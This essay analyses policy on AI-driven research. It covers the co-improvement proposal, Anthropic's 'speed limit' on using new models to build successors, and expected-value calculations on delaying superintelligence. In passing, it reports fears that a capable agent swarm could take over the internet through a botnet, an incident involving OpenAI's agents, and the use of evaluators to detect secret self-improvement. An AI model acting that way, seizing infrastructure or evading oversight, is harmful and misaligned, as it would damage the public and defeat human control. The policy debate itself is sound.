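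In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) of Meta's AI research laboratory accept that AI will eventually surpass people by a wide margin, and want people to help develop it. They propose training AI specifically to work with human researchers on AI research. Developers would create tests and training data for skills such as finding a good problem, planning an experiment together and working out why a method failed, much as they already do for coding.

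They claim that this would be faster than having AI improve itself, because people and AI are good at different things and AI can't yet do the research alone. They say it would also be safer, because people could steer at every step.

The claim about speed was reasonable in December 2025, but it looks less secure now. The best model in TasteVal was more efficient than the human experts, and calculations based on that test suggest progress sustains itself more easily when people are no longer involved. But TasteVal's problems had clear scores, and models still do badly at some of the open-ended work Epoch AI tested. Co-improvement may be faster for a few years and then lose its advantage, as human-computer teams did in chess.

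The claim about safety doesn't depend on speed. But people can steer only while they understand the research, and Weston and Foerster expect AI to do more and more of it. They also expect the process to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself, so augmentation in their plan is a way of building superintelligence.

AI companies were already doing something close to this in late 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, and Amodei said models couldn't yet build their successors without people.

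### Shared money, shared models

The two routes partly compete for resources, including scarce skilled staff. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models' abilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. The same people could presumably build tools for biologists. Javorsky wants a much larger share of funding to go to such tools, though investors in general AI might not pay for them.

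But each route also helps the other. The general models that scientists use for analysis and coding come from companies trying to build much more capable ones, so investment in superintelligence pays for many of the tools. Scientists' subscriptions help fund the next model, and a tool that makes researchers better at programming or planning experiments helps AI researchers too. Specialized systems such as AlphaFold are easier to separate, because a program that predicts protein structures can't help design its successor.

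Restricting what people do with a model may therefore be more practical than permitting tools and banning agents. A rule against using new models to improve AI, for example, would still let biologists use those models.

### What delay costs

About 150,000 people die every day, and around five million children a year die before they turn five. Better medicine could prevent many of these deaths. Suppose human researchers would cure cancer in 2200, while a superintelligence built in 2035 could cure it by 2040, after several years of trials. Even with slow trials, the cure would come 160 years sooner. A ten-year delay in the cure would mean roughly 100 million more cancer deaths at today's rate.

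If superintelligence halved all deaths, delaying it by ten years would result in about 270 million more deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about 8 billion people, so each percentage point of risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. By this count, the delay would save lives overall if it reduced the risk by more than about 3.4 percentage points. Counting people who would be born later would strengthen the case for waiting.

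Delay may do less harm than these figures suggest. Many people die of diseases that doctors can already treat, because they are poor or live far from a clinic, and new discoveries alone wouldn't save them. Delaying general agents needn't delay specialized medical tools either. However, some specialized tools are dangerous too. A model that was as good at designing viruses as today's models are at writing text could help someone start a pandemic, even if it had no goals of its own.

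Hosseini (2026), in *Does science need autonomous AI?*, doubts that autonomous systems would bring such large benefits. He argues that discoveries improve health only when research follows human values, which people disagree about and can't easily turn into instructions for a machine. Claims that autonomous AI is cheaper often leave out the cost of building it, supervising it and redoing work it got wrong. On urgent problems like climate change, he thinks scientists already know enough and governments need to act.

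The climate example is only partly convincing. Political will is a large part of the problem, but cheaper batteries would make the politics easier, and developing them requires research. Hosseini was writing in June 2026, before AI solved several of the most famous problems in mathematics, so his complaint that these systems produce a lot of low-quality work is weaker now, at least in fields where a computer can check the answer. His fear that scientists would be able to report what an autonomous system found but not how it found it has held up better. Mathematicians are roughly in that position with the Riemann hypothesis.

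Hosseini's alternative is for people to do the science and AI to check it, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Masullo's attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, which people checked with coding agents, is a good example. But the attempt failed, and the proof that succeeded came from Alpöge's work with Claude.

### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei, who once predicted that AI could fit a century of biology into a decade, now wants to slow its development. He gave two reasons in September 2026. AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its next generation, and the incident with OpenAI's agents showed what a more capable swarm might do. He feared that within a year, or even six months, a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

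Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or pursue a plan and researchers couldn't have learned much about those dangers from them. Today's models show the problems clearly enough to study. He believes an extra year or two spent making models pursue the goals people intend could greatly reduce the risk.

In November, he set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would pace frontier development more generally. He still rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits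 of advanced AI are large, and he thinks companies can build it safely.

The speed limit bears most directly on the two routes. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future models. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted only 14, which The Straits Times attributes partly to pressure from investors. If companies trained a new frontier model every six months, a 14-day wait would take up about 8 percent of the time between models, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would take up between a third and a half. Progress would slow by less than that, since the company could keep using its previous model during the wait. If AI's help makes progress nearly twice as fast, even removing that help altogether would only about double the time to superintelligence.

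Scientists in other fields could use the new model during the wait, but some of Anthropic's other measures do affect them. Constantin reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that it also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial". The company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems, which is evidence of useful work but doesn't show how much the risk of a catastrophe has fallen.

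Some critics don't trust the companies to set their own pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026) reports that some lawmakers want a ban on superintelligence and laws that make companies liable for harm. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI employee who resigned from Anthropic, as saying that the companies are "gambling with our lives".

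### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how risk changes the comparison. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones. Suppose that each year, tools produce as much progress as 2 years at today's pace, and superintelligence produces as much as 10. Suppose also that building superintelligence could cause a catastrophe that immediately ends all progress. The risk is 20 percent if somebody builds it now and p if they build it after ten years.

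Over the next 50 years, the expected progress is

build now: 0.8 × 10 × 50 = 400 years' worth

wait ten years: 2 × 10 + (1 − p) × 10 × 40 = 420 − 400p years' worth

Waiting is better only if p is below 5 percent, so ten years of safety work would have to remove three quarters of the risk. Over 500 years, building now gives 4,000 years' worth of progress, and waiting gives 20 + 4,900 × (1 − p). Waiting is then better if p is below about 19 percent, so the safety work would have to remove only about one percentage point of risk. The delay loses the same amount of progress in both cases, but a lower risk protects all the progress that comes later, and there is far more of it over 500 years.

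The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Assumptions | Waiting ten years pays if it cuts the risk below |
|---|---|
| Basic case: 50 years, present risk of 20 percent | 5 percent |
| 25 years | Never pays |
| 100 years | 13 percent |
| 500 years | 19 percent |
| No end date, but progress counts 1 percent less each year | 14 percent |
| The same, 2 percent less each year | 7 percent |
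| The same, 3 percent less each year | Never pays |
| 50 years, superintelligence gives only 5 years' worth a year | 10 percent |
| 50 years, tools give only 1.3 years' worth a year | 3 percent |
| 50 years, present risk of 10 percent | Never pays |
| 50 years, present risk of 50 percent | 42.5 percent |

Discounting has much the same effect as a shorter horizon. Economists often discount future benefits by a few percent a year, partly because people will probably be richer and need them less. At 3 percent, a ten-year wait isn't worthwhile even if it removes the risk entirely. Many philosophers reject discounting people's welfare merely because they live later, and their view gives a result closer to the 500-year case.

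Waiting for superintelligence loses less progress if slow experiments would limit research to five times today's pace, as in the earlier example where a fifth of research time can't be shortened. Better tools also reduce the loss, because science moves faster during the wait.

A much smaller reduction in risk is enough to justify a shorter delay. Over 50 years, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from 20 percent to below 17.5 percent. If Amodei is right that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, the case for pacing is strong even for someone who cares only about the next 50 years. Waiting 30 years for genetically enhanced researchers to help would never be worthwhile over 50 years, but it would be over 500 years if they cut the risk to below about 16 percent.

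Expected progress is a questionable goal. By this measure, using tools forever is better than building superintelligence now only if the risk is above 80 percent, yet few people would accept a 79 percent chance of human extinction for faster science. The measure includes the discoveries lost in a catastrophe but not the deaths. As the earlier count of lives shows, someone who gave those deaths separate weight would delay superintelligence for even a much smaller reduction in risk.

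### Does waiting lower the risk, and will rivals wait?

In the calculation, risk falls with time, but waiting alone does not reduce it. Amodei objects to thinking of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because the danger depends on how carefully people build it. Safety research during the wait might cut the risk a great deal, but the risk might even rise if companies stockpiled chips and then rushed. Other dangers also continue in the meantime. If war, pandemics or misused tools had a 0.5 percent chance each year of ending progress, and a safe superintelligence would remove that danger, a ten-year wait would no longer increase expected progress over 50 years, even if it made superintelligence perfectly safe.

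A company that waits alone may achieve little. Suppose waiting ten years would cut its own risk to 2 percent and give 412 years' worth of progress over 50 years, compared with 400 if it didn't wait. If it waits, a less careful rival might build superintelligence immediately with a 30 percent risk, which would give 350. Waiting alone would be a mistake if the chance of a rival doing this was above about 19 percent. Over 500 years, the threshold rises to about 62 percent. Since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, a rival would very probably build superintelligence during a ten-year wait.

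This is why Amodei's plan combines measures that a company can take alone with ones that need other companies and governments. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that major developers backed Amodei's call in September, but policymakers' reactions varied between countries. The plan's last step is an agreement with authoritarian governments, and Amodei acknowledges that their compliance would be hard to check. Evaluators working inside the companies could help, because they could see whether a company was secretly using a new model to build the next one.
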